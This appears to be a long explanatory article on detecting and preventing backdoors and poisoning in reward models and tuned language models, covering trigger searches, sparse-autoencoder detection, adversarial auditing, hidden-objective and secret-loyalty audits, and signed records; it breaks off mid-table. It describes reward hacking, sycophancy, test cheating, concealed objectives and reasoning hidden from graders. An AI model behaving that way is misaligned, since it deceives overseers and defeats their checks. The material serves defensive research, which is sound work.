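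A reward model should be easier to search than a language model in one respect. The third-placed team couldn't calculate how changing the trigger would affect the reward, because the language model had to write an answer in between. An inspector testing a reward model can calculate the effect on *D* directly and use it to choose which tokens to try next.

Finding a harmful string doesn't prove that anyone planted it. For one model, the winning team found a string that produced worse answers than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it.

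### Reading internal features

Another approach is to look for signs of a backdoor in the reward model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder helps by translating this activity into a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. If *h* is the activity at one layer, the autoencoder computes features *z* and tries to rebuild *h* from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

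ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the last term penalises the use of many features at once.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from May 2026, used 16,384 such features to detect and repair inputs that flip a reward model's ranking without changing which answer is better. The researchers produced three kinds of flip:

- **Paraphrase.** They found the five tokens in each answer to which the scores were most sensitive and had GPT-4o reword the text there. They repeated this up to 15 times, or until the ranking flipped.
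- **Added phrases.** They appended a warning to the better answer, such as a remark that it might be harmful, and an endorsement to the worse one.
- **Backdoor.** They inserted the trigger into prompts for one of Rando and Tramèr's reward models, trained with 10% of the data poisoned.

They tested that model and three reward models with no known tampering, using Anthropic's harmlessness data and a set of factual questions. On the harmlessness data, paraphrases flipped 38% to 53% of the other three models' correct rankings, and added phrases flipped 33% to 76%. For the poisoned model, the figures were 31% and 27%. It also had the highest accuracy of the four on unaltered pairs, at 74%. An inspector who compared the models on accuracy and these two flip rates would therefore have chosen the one with the backdoor. The poisoned model may have done well because its training data came from the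 same collection as the test data.

To detect flips, the researchers trained a small classifier on the difference between the two answers' features to distinguish altered pairs from ordinary ones. They also tried two repairs. Steering suppresses the 200 features that the alteration activates most, and residual correction trains a small add-on to adjust the score. The table shows the results for the poisoned model on the harmlessness data.

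| Kind of flip | Rankings flipped | Detection accuracy, raw activity | Detection accuracy, sparse features | Repaired by steering | Repaired by correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 30.7% | 51.4% | 92.7% | 35.4% | 26.6% |
| Added phrases | 26.6% | 73.6% | 98.2% | 50.4% | 92.0% |
| Backdoor | 92.5% | 54.3% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 21.3% |

Steering restored almost all the rankings that the trigger had flipped and kept 95.6% of the ordinary ones correct. Suppressing 200 random features restored only 14%, so the choice of features mattered. Residual correction mostly failed on the backdoor, although it repaired 91.5% of the flips on factual questions. Steering also reduced accuracy on a general benchmark from 83% to 60% when the researchers used it against paraphrases in an untampered Qwen reward model.

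The main limitation for an inspector is that the researchers knew the trigger. They trained the classifier on pairs containing it and used such pairs to select the features to suppress. A developer who knew the trigger could delete the word from every prompt instead. The result shows that the backdoor leaves a recognisable trace inside the reward model, but it does not show that anyone could find that trace without already knowing the trigger.

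The researchers tested whether detection carries over to unfamiliar alterations of the other two kinds, using an untampered Llama reward model. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% on new warnings and endorsements, and from 94.6% to 72.5% on paraphrases written by Claude instead of GPT-4o. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognise a particular writer's style. The researchers did not test an unseen trigger, and they leave detection without prior knowledge to future work.

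### Training an adversary

An inspector can train a language model to find answers that the reward model overrates, without specifying what to look for. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this model the Hacker. A second model, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good. PPO trains the Hacker to earn both a high reward and a high probability from the Auditor, and the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's latest answers.

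Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the Auditor needs a rule for choosing examples of exploitation. Beigi and colleagues score each answer by

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

*G* measures how much more reward the Hacker's answer gets than the answer people preferred, relative to the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. *C* measures whether the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same internal direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then *G* is 2, and if *C* is 0.2, *S* is 1.6. The Hacker's answer is suspicious because it earns a large extra reward for something other than what people liked.

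After this contest, the developer freezes the Auditor and uses its estimate *A* to reduce suspicious rewards during ordinary training:

$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

With γ at 2, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.71 when *A* is 0.89, the Auditor's average estimate for genuine answers, and to 0.04 when *A* is 0.21, its average for exploitative ones. The formula works only for positive rewards, because it would raise a negative score such as −2 towards zero.

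The table compares language models based on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with and without the Auditor. In the coding tasks, cheating meant writing code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem.

| | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with retrained reward model | PPO with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
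| Cheating on coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The third column shows the results when the researchers instead used the Hacker's answers to retrain the reward model. Retraining achieved much of the improvement, so the Hacker is useful for testing even without the Auditor.

At the chosen settings, the Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of genuine and exploitative answers. The paper also reports an average AUC of 0.82, which is too low to be consistent with those error rates on the same data, so the two measurements presumably used different test sets. An Auditor trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on length, and vice versa, but Auditors transferred poorly to or from coding, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62.

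This approach is better suited to detecting reward hacking than sabotage. The Hacker controls its answers but not the prompts, so it would never encounter a trigger that was absent from the prompts. The Auditor also takes its examples of good answers from the preference data. The researchers check these examples against separate measures of quality, but a developer without such measures could train the Auditor to treat the attacker's preferred answers as genuinely good. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may require other methods. The Hacker might still expose poisoning that doesn't use a trigger, such as the attack that made answers longer, because it would learn that longer answers get higher rewards.

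### Telling tampering from ordinary faults

These tests can show that a reward model misbehaves, but the cause is often unclear. A preference for freedom over love could come from the base model, honest annotators, or someone who altered the labels.

The most informative check is to train a second reward model from the same base on data the developer trusts. If the odd preference appears again, the base model probably caused it. If it disappears, the inspector can change the data, the training software and the weights file one at a time to find the source. Using a different base for the second model would make the result harder to interpret, because the choice of base accounted for over a quarter of the variation between reward models' token rankings in the 2025 study.

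As with an ensemble, though, both reward models could inherit a backdoor from the shared base. A second reference from another model family would help. Llama and Gemma reward models differ moderately in how they rank words about values, whereas a strong backdoor reverses most rankings, so an inspector with a candidate trigger should be able to tell a backdoor from an ordinary difference between families.

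The kind of input that causes a flip is another clue to tampering, although the flip rate alone is not. In Beaver-7B, a safety-trained reward model with no known tampering, added phrases flipped 99.4% of the correct rankings on factual questions, compared with 96.9% for the trigger in the poisoned model. But those phrases called the good answer dangerous and the bad one safe. A meaningless string that reverses rankings on unrelated subjects is much harder to explain without tampering, especially if the inspector didn't have to optimise it.

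The best evidence would come from the training data. An inspector who finds a candidate trigger can search for the preference pairs that contain it and check whether their labels are consistently reversed. Even consistent reversal wouldn't establish intent, because a software error could reverse the labels in one batch whose pairs happened to share a phrase.

A reward model's faults affect the policy only through the scores, so it makes no difference to the policy what caused them. A developer therefore shouldn't approve a reward model just because its faults seem accidental.

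The right response to a fault in a reward model depends on its cause. More preference data can reduce an inherited bias, but if a supplier poisoned the data, buying more from that supplier could make the problem worse. Tampering is also a reason to distrust everything else the same party handled. An ordinary fault is likely to show up in everyday use because nobody tried to hide it, whereas an attacker can keep a backdoor inactive until they want to use it.

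### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Better tests may not solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, if certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. In their scenario, a company trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's output by slightly altering the input.

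"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any model and hidden from an inspector who can only submit inputs and see outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves differently from the original only when the input carries a valid signature. Even an inspector who could also query the original model would have no feasible way to find an input on which the two differ. The result is directly relevant to a customer or regulator who can test a reward model only through an online service.

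The other result holds even if the inspector sees all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random features. Detecting the backdoor would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible, such as certain ones about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

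This second proof doesn't apply to large transformers, which real reward models are, but that doesn't mean their backdoors are detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which researchers built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. In such cases, the attacker must control the weights or the randomness, as a training platform could.

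An annotator or data supplier who relies on false labels has less power. Kaneko argues that if a model can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it in the same way, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The argument extends to poisoned preference pairs and to the whole sequence from reward model to policy, but not to attacks that hide information in specially altered inputs.

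In an experiment on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the trigger was a list of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule. When the rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

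However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to get them. Kaneko obtained some with an existing search method called Piccolo, which worked well for triggers made of up to eight separate strings but mostly failed at ten. The search also used the exact sentence that the backdoored model would produce. An inspector of a reward model has no such sentence but can instead search for inverted rankings, which *D* measures.

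Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, since they show that the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can destroy the attacker's small alteration, but only if the defender knows roughly how large it is. The nearest equivalent for a reward model would be to reword every prompt before scoring the answers. This would probably remove a secret word, but a careful rewording might well preserve an angry tone.

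## Auditing the language model after tuning

A developer who can't vouch for a reward model can still test the language model tuned against it. Testing it makes sense because a corrupted reward matters only if it changed the language model's behaviour. Customers and regulators may have no other option, since many of them will never see the reward model. But the auditor has to find the change without knowing what it is. In published experiments, auditors have found hidden behaviour in some models, and their success depended heavily on what they already knew and on how the model had learned the behaviour.

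### What a run of clean tests proves

The simplest audit is to send the model many prompts and count the bad answers. Suppose *n* prompts produce none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

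An auditor who finds no failures in *n* tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had the side effect.

| Prompts tested without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Failures this still allows in a billion prompts |
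|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day.

The bound also holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, which is the bigger problem for anyone looking for a backdoor. Suppose a trigger word occurs in one of every ten million ordinary prompts and always produces a harmful answer. A test with 3,000 ordinary prompts has a 0.03% chance of including it, and the auditor would need 30 million prompts for a 95% chance. Someone who knows the word can get a harmful answer every time by putting it in every prompt. The auditor's estimate would still be correct for ordinary prompts, but it would not apply to that person's prompts.

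Random testing is more likely to set off a trigger that ordinary users supply, such as the angry tone that Dutta and colleagues used. If one test prompt in 1,000 were an angry, violent request and the model complied with 72% of those requests, about 4,200 prompts would give a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer. The auditor would still have to work out that the anger caused it.

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test prompt by estimating how often it would produce the bad behaviour if the model answered it many times. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts to forecast the risk in a larger set. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third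 with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 100,000 has a chance of about 1.7%. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. It is useful for risks that grow gradually as prompts get more provocative, but a model with a well-made backdoor responds about as safely as a clean model when the trigger is absent, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

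*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method with a similar limitation. It searches for rare failures in stages, each time keeping the prompts that produced the worst answers and generating similar ones. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000, and the method can work with as few as 200 test prompts. However, it needs a measure of severity that rises as the search gets closer to a failure. The team measured the length and repetitiveness of answers, which can rise gradually, but a backdoored model may give no sign until the whole trigger is present. Eshra and colleagues also caution that their probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts and do not estimate how often a behaviour would occur in real use.

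### Finding an objective that the model conceals

An auditor can also investigate instead of sampling at random. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit a set of invented reward-model biases, meaning features that a reward model supposedly favours for no good reason. One bias was towards answers that mention a country's population in brackets, even when it is irrelevant. They also trained the model not to admit what it was doing. Four teams with different levels of access then tried to discover the objective.

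*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, whereas sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. The study also introduced a method that needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own, which may bring out knowledge it withholds when answering as the assistant.

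This is the most encouraging result for anyone auditing a model tuned against a doubtful reward, because the hidden objective was about reward-model flaws. But it comes from one model and four teams, and a team that has learned the hidden objective can't repeat the test.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B for it to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as successful if any guess was right.

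| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus varied openings for raw text that the model continues | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus varied conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus varied opening words forced on the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

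In the top three rows, a second language model wrote the prompts. When the agent wrote its own, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. The last method did harm because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. When it could make the model write user messages, those messages included the trigger, a claim to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations. This worked even on models whose training had adjusted only how they answered, not how they predicted users' messages. Nobody seems to have tried it on a model that learned a trigger through reinforcement learning.

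How a model learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as which tools the agent used. Some models were trained on documents describing the behaviour, and others on example conversations. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of document-trained models that had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, and in 22.2% of investigations of conversation-trained models that had received the stronger kind. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped somewhat with the first group and hurt slightly with the second.

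The second group is probably the better comparison, because a policy tuned against a corrupted reward model was never trained on a description of what it learned. However, the concealment training makes these models harder to audit than many poisoned ones would be, because an annotator who flips labels has little opportunity to teach the language model not to reveal its behavior.

### Training a model to report on its own answers

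In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) studied an open copy, built on Llama-3.3-70B, of the model with the invented reward-model biases. They trained a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model answers, so it can't affect what users see. Afterwards, the auditor switches the adapter on and tells the model to review its answer honestly. The model writes a short review that ends with a pass or a fail.

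Training the adapter required examples of honest reviews. The researchers had models answer questions with and without instructions that encouraged bad behaviour, such as flattering the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the reviews, with access to any instructions the model had received. None of the examples involved the invented biases.

The researchers tested the adapter on a mixture of answers, half of which exploited one of the biases.

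| Who reviewed the answers | Exploiting answers failed | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The audited model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| With adapter, trained on an ordinary model's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| With adapter, trained on the audited model's own answers | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The training data for the last row excluded every topic related to reward hacking, so the adapter had learned something more general than how to spot that kind of fault. On a smaller model, the method was right 90.6% of the time on topics absent from training, compared with 81.0% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

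The paper contrasts its 96% accuracy with a rate near 0% for earlier methods, but that rate measures only how often the model confessed when asked to review itself. Most of the human teams found the objective. The ordinary Llama model is a fairer baseline. It had no information about the biases and still gave a failing verdict to 46.1% of the exploiting answers, presumably because some of them look odd, as an irrelevant population figure would. So a reader with only the text could have achieved about half of the improvement over no detection. The researchers also trained each version only once, and they reported the best result from two to four wordings of the review instruction.

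Testing on an even mixture of answers that exploit a bias and answers that don't makes any detector look more precise than it would be when exploits are rare. If one answer in 100 exploited a bias, then among 10,000 answers the adapter would correctly fail about 97 and wrongly fail about 465. Only 17% of the failed answers would be real cases, but a reader who saw the same strange habit in several reviews would have good reason to investigate it.

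Backdoors are hard to catch this way because the adapter reviews answers, and a backdoored model gives good answers without the trigger. An accurate review would pass them. Dietz and colleagues also switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked the model about itself. In many cases, it said it had reward-model biases and listed several. If that worked for backdoors, the auditor wouldn't need the trigger. However, the model had learned about its biases partly from documents that described them, and its reviews sometimes cited a fictional Oxford study. A model that had only received higher rewards for certain answers might have nothing comparable to report. The method did badly on fabricated statistics unless the training covered them, and the researchers suspect that a model may invent a figure without registering that it is false.

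The auditor also needs the weights to train an adapter, which rules out a customer who can only send prompts.

### A loyalty that auditors missed

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to favour one person or organisation. Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could find one in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The loyalty came from poisoned training data. The models encouraged harmful action when a user with extreme views wanted to help a particular politician, and otherwise behaved normally. Few conversations would meet these conditions, but in those that did, the main models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time.

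The researchers first questioned the model in five fixed ways, including direct questions and forced opening words. They sampled 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. Three further 7B models had been trained on data in which only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the examples were poisoned.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate, main models | Detection rate, three diluted models |
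|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| Also when the loyalty becomes active | 0% | 0% |
| Also whom it serves, but not when it becomes active | 0–17% | 0–3% |

No detections in 30 answers means only that a technique's true success rate is probably below 10% (by the rule of three). But every technique scored zero on every model in the first three rows, so the conclusion doesn't depend on any single result. Dilution didn't weaken the loyalty much, since the three diluted models still showed it in 56% to 65% of the conversations designed to activate it.

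Petri, the automated auditing program, did no better in the first three situations. When the auditor knew both whom the loyalty served and when it became active, Petri elicited the loyalty in 40% to 50% of attempts on the main models. But the untrained 1.5B model produced similar answers in 70% of attempts, so even this auditor couldn't rely on the raw rate.

Comparing politicians worked better. With the fixed techniques and full knowledge, the 7B model gave loyal answers in 18% of cases for the real beneficiary and in 4% to 8% for four other politicians. An auditor who already has a suspicion can therefore check it. Without one, testing 50 possible beneficiaries under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations, and the right combination might not be among those tested.

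Reading the training data was more productive. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given no hint of what to look for and rated 100 random examples from each diluted dataset on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned examples expected among 100 | Examples rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

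The monitor raised two false alarms each time, but the second time there were fewer poisoned examples to find. This may explain why the share of correct alarms fell from 71% to 33%, though the counts are tiny. The study reports how many alarms were correct but not how many poisoned examples the monitor missed. Based on the expected number of poisoned examples, the monitor gave the top rating to between a third and a half of them.

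If the same rates held for a dataset of 100,000 examples with 500 poisoned, the monitor would flag about 200 of the poisoned examples and nearly 2,000 clean ones. This performance is within the range of the filters described earlier, and a developer could have people read the flagged examples. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one correct alarm is enough to start an investigation. This is reasonable when the poisoned data is as blatant as it was here, with an assistant urging users towards violence. They acknowledge that subtler data might evade the monitor, as the text in *Phantom Transfer* did.

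The loyalty came from supervised training, so the harmful answers could be read in the training dataset. If it had come from a tampered grader, the harmful answers would have existed only during reinforcement learning, and monitoring the dataset would have missed them unless the developer had saved the policy's answers and their scores.

### Reconstructing the reward from the tuned model

Even if nobody kept the reward scores, the tuned model carries some information about them. Under the regularised objective, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β), so an auditor can work back from the change in probabilities to the difference in reward between two answers. Suppose the starting model complied with a request 10% of the time and otherwise refused, and the tuned model complies 60% of the time. Tuning has multiplied the odds of complying by 13.5. With β at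 0.5, that corresponds to a reward 1.3 points higher for complying than for refusing.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do this from samples, without the reward model, the training logs or either model's probabilities. For each prompt, they take one answer from the tuned model and *K* answers from the starting model, with *K* usually set at four. They then train a new scoring model *R* to pick out the tuned model's answer, where the probability it gives to answer *i* is

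$$P(i) = \frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} \exp R(x,y_j)}$$

If *R* gives the tuned model's answer a score of 2 and each of the four others 0, that answer gets a probability of 65%. Training raises this probability, so *R* learns to give high scores to whatever tuning made more common.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B, now an old model, with five known reward models. On average, the reconstructed reward ranked two answers in the same order as the real one 85.8% of the time. When they tuned the starting model again with the reconstructed reward, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original tuned model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the two were almost equally good.

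A developer could use the reconstruction to check whether the language model was tuned with the reward the developer had approved. If a platform had flipped the labels on a whole topic, the reconstruction should disagree with a clean reward model far more often on that topic than elsewhere. The check would miss small alterations, because even a good reconstruction is wrong on 14% of pairs. Nobody has tested the method on deliberate tampering.

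Beigi and colleagues used it to look for reward hacking instead. They broke the reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder and picked out the features that were unusually active in known examples of hacking. The resulting score separated hacked answers from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 for three kinds of fault, including padded answers and needless refusals. Penalising the suspect features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of a fault to find its features, so an auditor must already know what the fault looks like.

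The researchers acknowledge that the reconstruction isn't unique, because different rewards can produce the same policy. It also covers only the prompts the auditor samples. If none of them contains the trigger, the reconstruction would look sound, because on such prompts a backdoored policy has learned to do what a clean reward model would reward.

Comparing the tuned model with the starting model shows only what tuning changed. If the backdoor was already in the starting model, both models have it, and it largely cancels out in the comparison. The auditor therefore needs a starting model that is trustworthy and is known to be the one tuning began from.

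## Records, signatures and access control

Comparing a tuned model with its starting model is useful only if the auditor has the right starting model, which good records can confirm. Records can also show which preference data, reward model and grader prompt a training run used, and whether someone changed a label or weights file along the way, but not whether the data was trustworthy to begin with.

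### A hash chain for preference labels

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer who records a dataset's hash can recompute it before training to check whether the dataset has changed.

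A hash chain also helps to locate the change, because it hashes each record together with the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, m_i)$$

Here *m_i* is record number *i*, which in practice would hold the prompt, both answers, the label and the annotator's identity. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so suppose *H* multiplies the previous value by 37, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. In this example, each record is the pair's number followed by 1 if the annotator chose answer A or 2 if they chose answer B. The chain starts from 0.

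The prompt in pair 3 is a question about how to wreck a neighbour's car, with a secret word at the end. A dishonest annotator chooses answer B, which gives instructions, over answer A, which is a refusal.

| Pair | Label submitted | Record | Chain value | Chain value if someone later changes pair 2 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | A | 21 | 428 | 429 |
| 3 | B (dishonest) | 32 | 868 | 905 |
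| 4 | A | 41 | 157 | 526 |

The developer signs the final value, 157, with a private key. If an attacker later flips the label of pair 2, the chain ends in 526 and the signature no longer matches. The attacker can recompute the whole chain but can't sign 526 without the private key. If the developer kept the intermediate values where the attacker couldn't edit them, the first value that differs, 429, identifies pair 2 as the altered pair.

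The dishonest label in pair 3 passes the check because the chain contains exactly what the annotator submitted. If an honest colleague overwrote it with A, the final value would change to 120 and the check would fail, just as it would for an attacker's edit. Corrections therefore have to be new signed entries that give the pair, the new label and the person responsible.

A signature check can detect only changes made after signing. If each annotator's software signs every label at submission, the developer can detect changes by the data supplier, but not if the supplier makes them before signing the finished dataset and that is the only signature. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for data suppliers to provide auditable records of who handled the data, but says that the methods for this still need research.

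### Signing the reward model and the grader prompt

A developer can hash and sign reward-model weights in the same way. The signed statement should include the hashes of the preference data, the starting model and the training code, so an investigator can trace the reward model back to them. The reinforcement learning job should recompute the weights' hash every time it loads them, and stop if the hash doesn't match the signed one.

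An ordinary computer can hash a reward model the size of InstructGPT's in about a minute or less, since its 6 billion parameters take up about 12 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The reward model is also easier to protect than the policy, because its weights normally stay fixed while the policy trains. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a model in training has no stable hash to check against, since its weights keep changing.

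Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) the most promising defence against swapped models. They are less worried about direct edits to weights, because crude damage causes a visible jump in the model's loss. An edit designed to leave ordinary behaviour intact might not cause this jump, but it would still change the checkpoint's hash.

Rubrics, grader prompts and checking programs are small text files, so the developer can sign those too. The signature would expose an unauthorised edit, but it would not help against Ding and colleagues' altered rubrics if the people authorised to sign mistook the edits for improvements.

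### Logging the rewards

A reward log would record every answer the policy wrote, the grader's score, the final reward after any further processing, and the grader's hash. It needs both the score and the final reward because an attacker can change the score after it is issued without changing the grader. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, for example, the training code reversed the sign of some rewards after a judge had scored the answers.

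Such a log is small compared with a full record of training. The full record that Banerjee and Aarne describe could include, for each training step, the weights before and after, the gradients, the optimiser's internal state, the random seeds and the batch of data. They expect this to cause major storage problems. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so saving them at each of 10,000 steps would need 1.4 million gigabytes. Khursheed and colleagues' runs used 1,024 answers per step. At about 4 kilobytes per answer, the text of all the answers over 10,000 steps would fit in about 41 gigabytes. The scores would add very little. Long agent transcripts would need more space, but still far less than the weights.

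The log also needs protection from an attacker who wants to edit it. Write-once storage prevents changes to existing entries, and a hash chain makes changes detectable if someone keeps a recent hash where the attacker can't alter it.

Detailed logs of each grader's inputs also help developers find mistakes. OpenAI has disclosed that some graders used to train recent models had access to the policies' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This can teach a policy to leave incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake, which affected 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. In both cases, the graders received inputs that the developers had not meant them to see, although no outsider had interfered.

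### Requiring two people to approve a change

A signature offers little protection if one person can sign anything. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that several people authorise changes to datasets and data filters, as well as the release of new models. A developer could apply the same rule to reward-model weights, rubrics and the code that processes scores.

When a second person must approve each change, choosing that person at random makes collusion harder. Suppose 40 engineers can approve changes and two of them are colluding. If the engineer making a change picks the reviewer, the accomplice can approve every one. If the system picks at random, the accomplice is chosen once in 39 attempts on average, and every other attempt shows the change to an honest colleague. That colleague still has to recognise the problem, so reviewers of a rubric should see how it performs on human-labelled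 prompts beyond the usual benchmark.

Senior staff are harder to constrain. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives often have the authority to override security controls and can present unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers are less visible and work directly with the data and weights. Splitting knowledge of the data filters among separate teams would make sabotage harder for any one insider, but Banerjee and Aarne concede that it reduces productivity and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system.

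### Attesting the run and repeating part of it

A correct dataset hash does not prove that training used the dataset's labels. The malicious platform in Entezami and Naseh's study left the user's copy unchanged and flipped the labels during training. Attestation can provide some of the missing evidence. Some processors contain a private key that the machine's owner can't read. They can hash the software they load and sign the result, and that software can add hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced.

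A customer could then check which program trained a reward model without trusting the platform's staff. The program might still be malicious, and its attestation would be valid even if the code flipped labels, so someone independent has to inspect the code that was hashed. In *Building Trust in AI*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller recommend that organisations that outsource training combine data integrity checks, records of a model's lineage and verification during training. They work at Intel, which sells processors with attestation features.

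An auditor can also repeat parts of the process. The test that takes the least work is to rescore a random sample of logged answers with the signed reward model. If someone altered 5% of the scores, a sample of 59 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one altered score. If someone altered only one score in 10,000, the auditor would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance. When comparing the new scores with the logged ones, the auditor has to allow for small rounding differences, and for larger variation if the grader is a language model that samples its verdicts.

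Rescoring doesn't reveal a poisoned reward model, because the model would give the same corrupted score both times. To check for poisoning, the auditor would have to retrain the reward model from the signed data with independent software and test where the two versions disagree. Retraining would still reproduce a backdoor if the signed labels were falsified.

Repeating the policy's training is more expensive, and it is less exact because two runs with the same settings can produce slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play, and they call for research on training that gives identical results each time.

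Suppose that problem were solved and a developer divided a 10,000-step run into 100 segments, saving the policy between them. An auditor who repeated five segments at random would have a 68% chance of catching an attacker who tampered with 20 of them, but only a 5% chance if the attacker tampered with one. Tampering with one segment might be enough to do harm, since Khursheed and colleagues' corrupted reward did most of its damage within 60 steps. Auditors should therefore repeat segments that look suspicious in the reward log as well as random ones.

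### Proposals for tracking everything

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note, proposes research for three levels of security at an AI company. It is mainly about secret loyalties and about passwords that remove a model's safeguards.

| Protection | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
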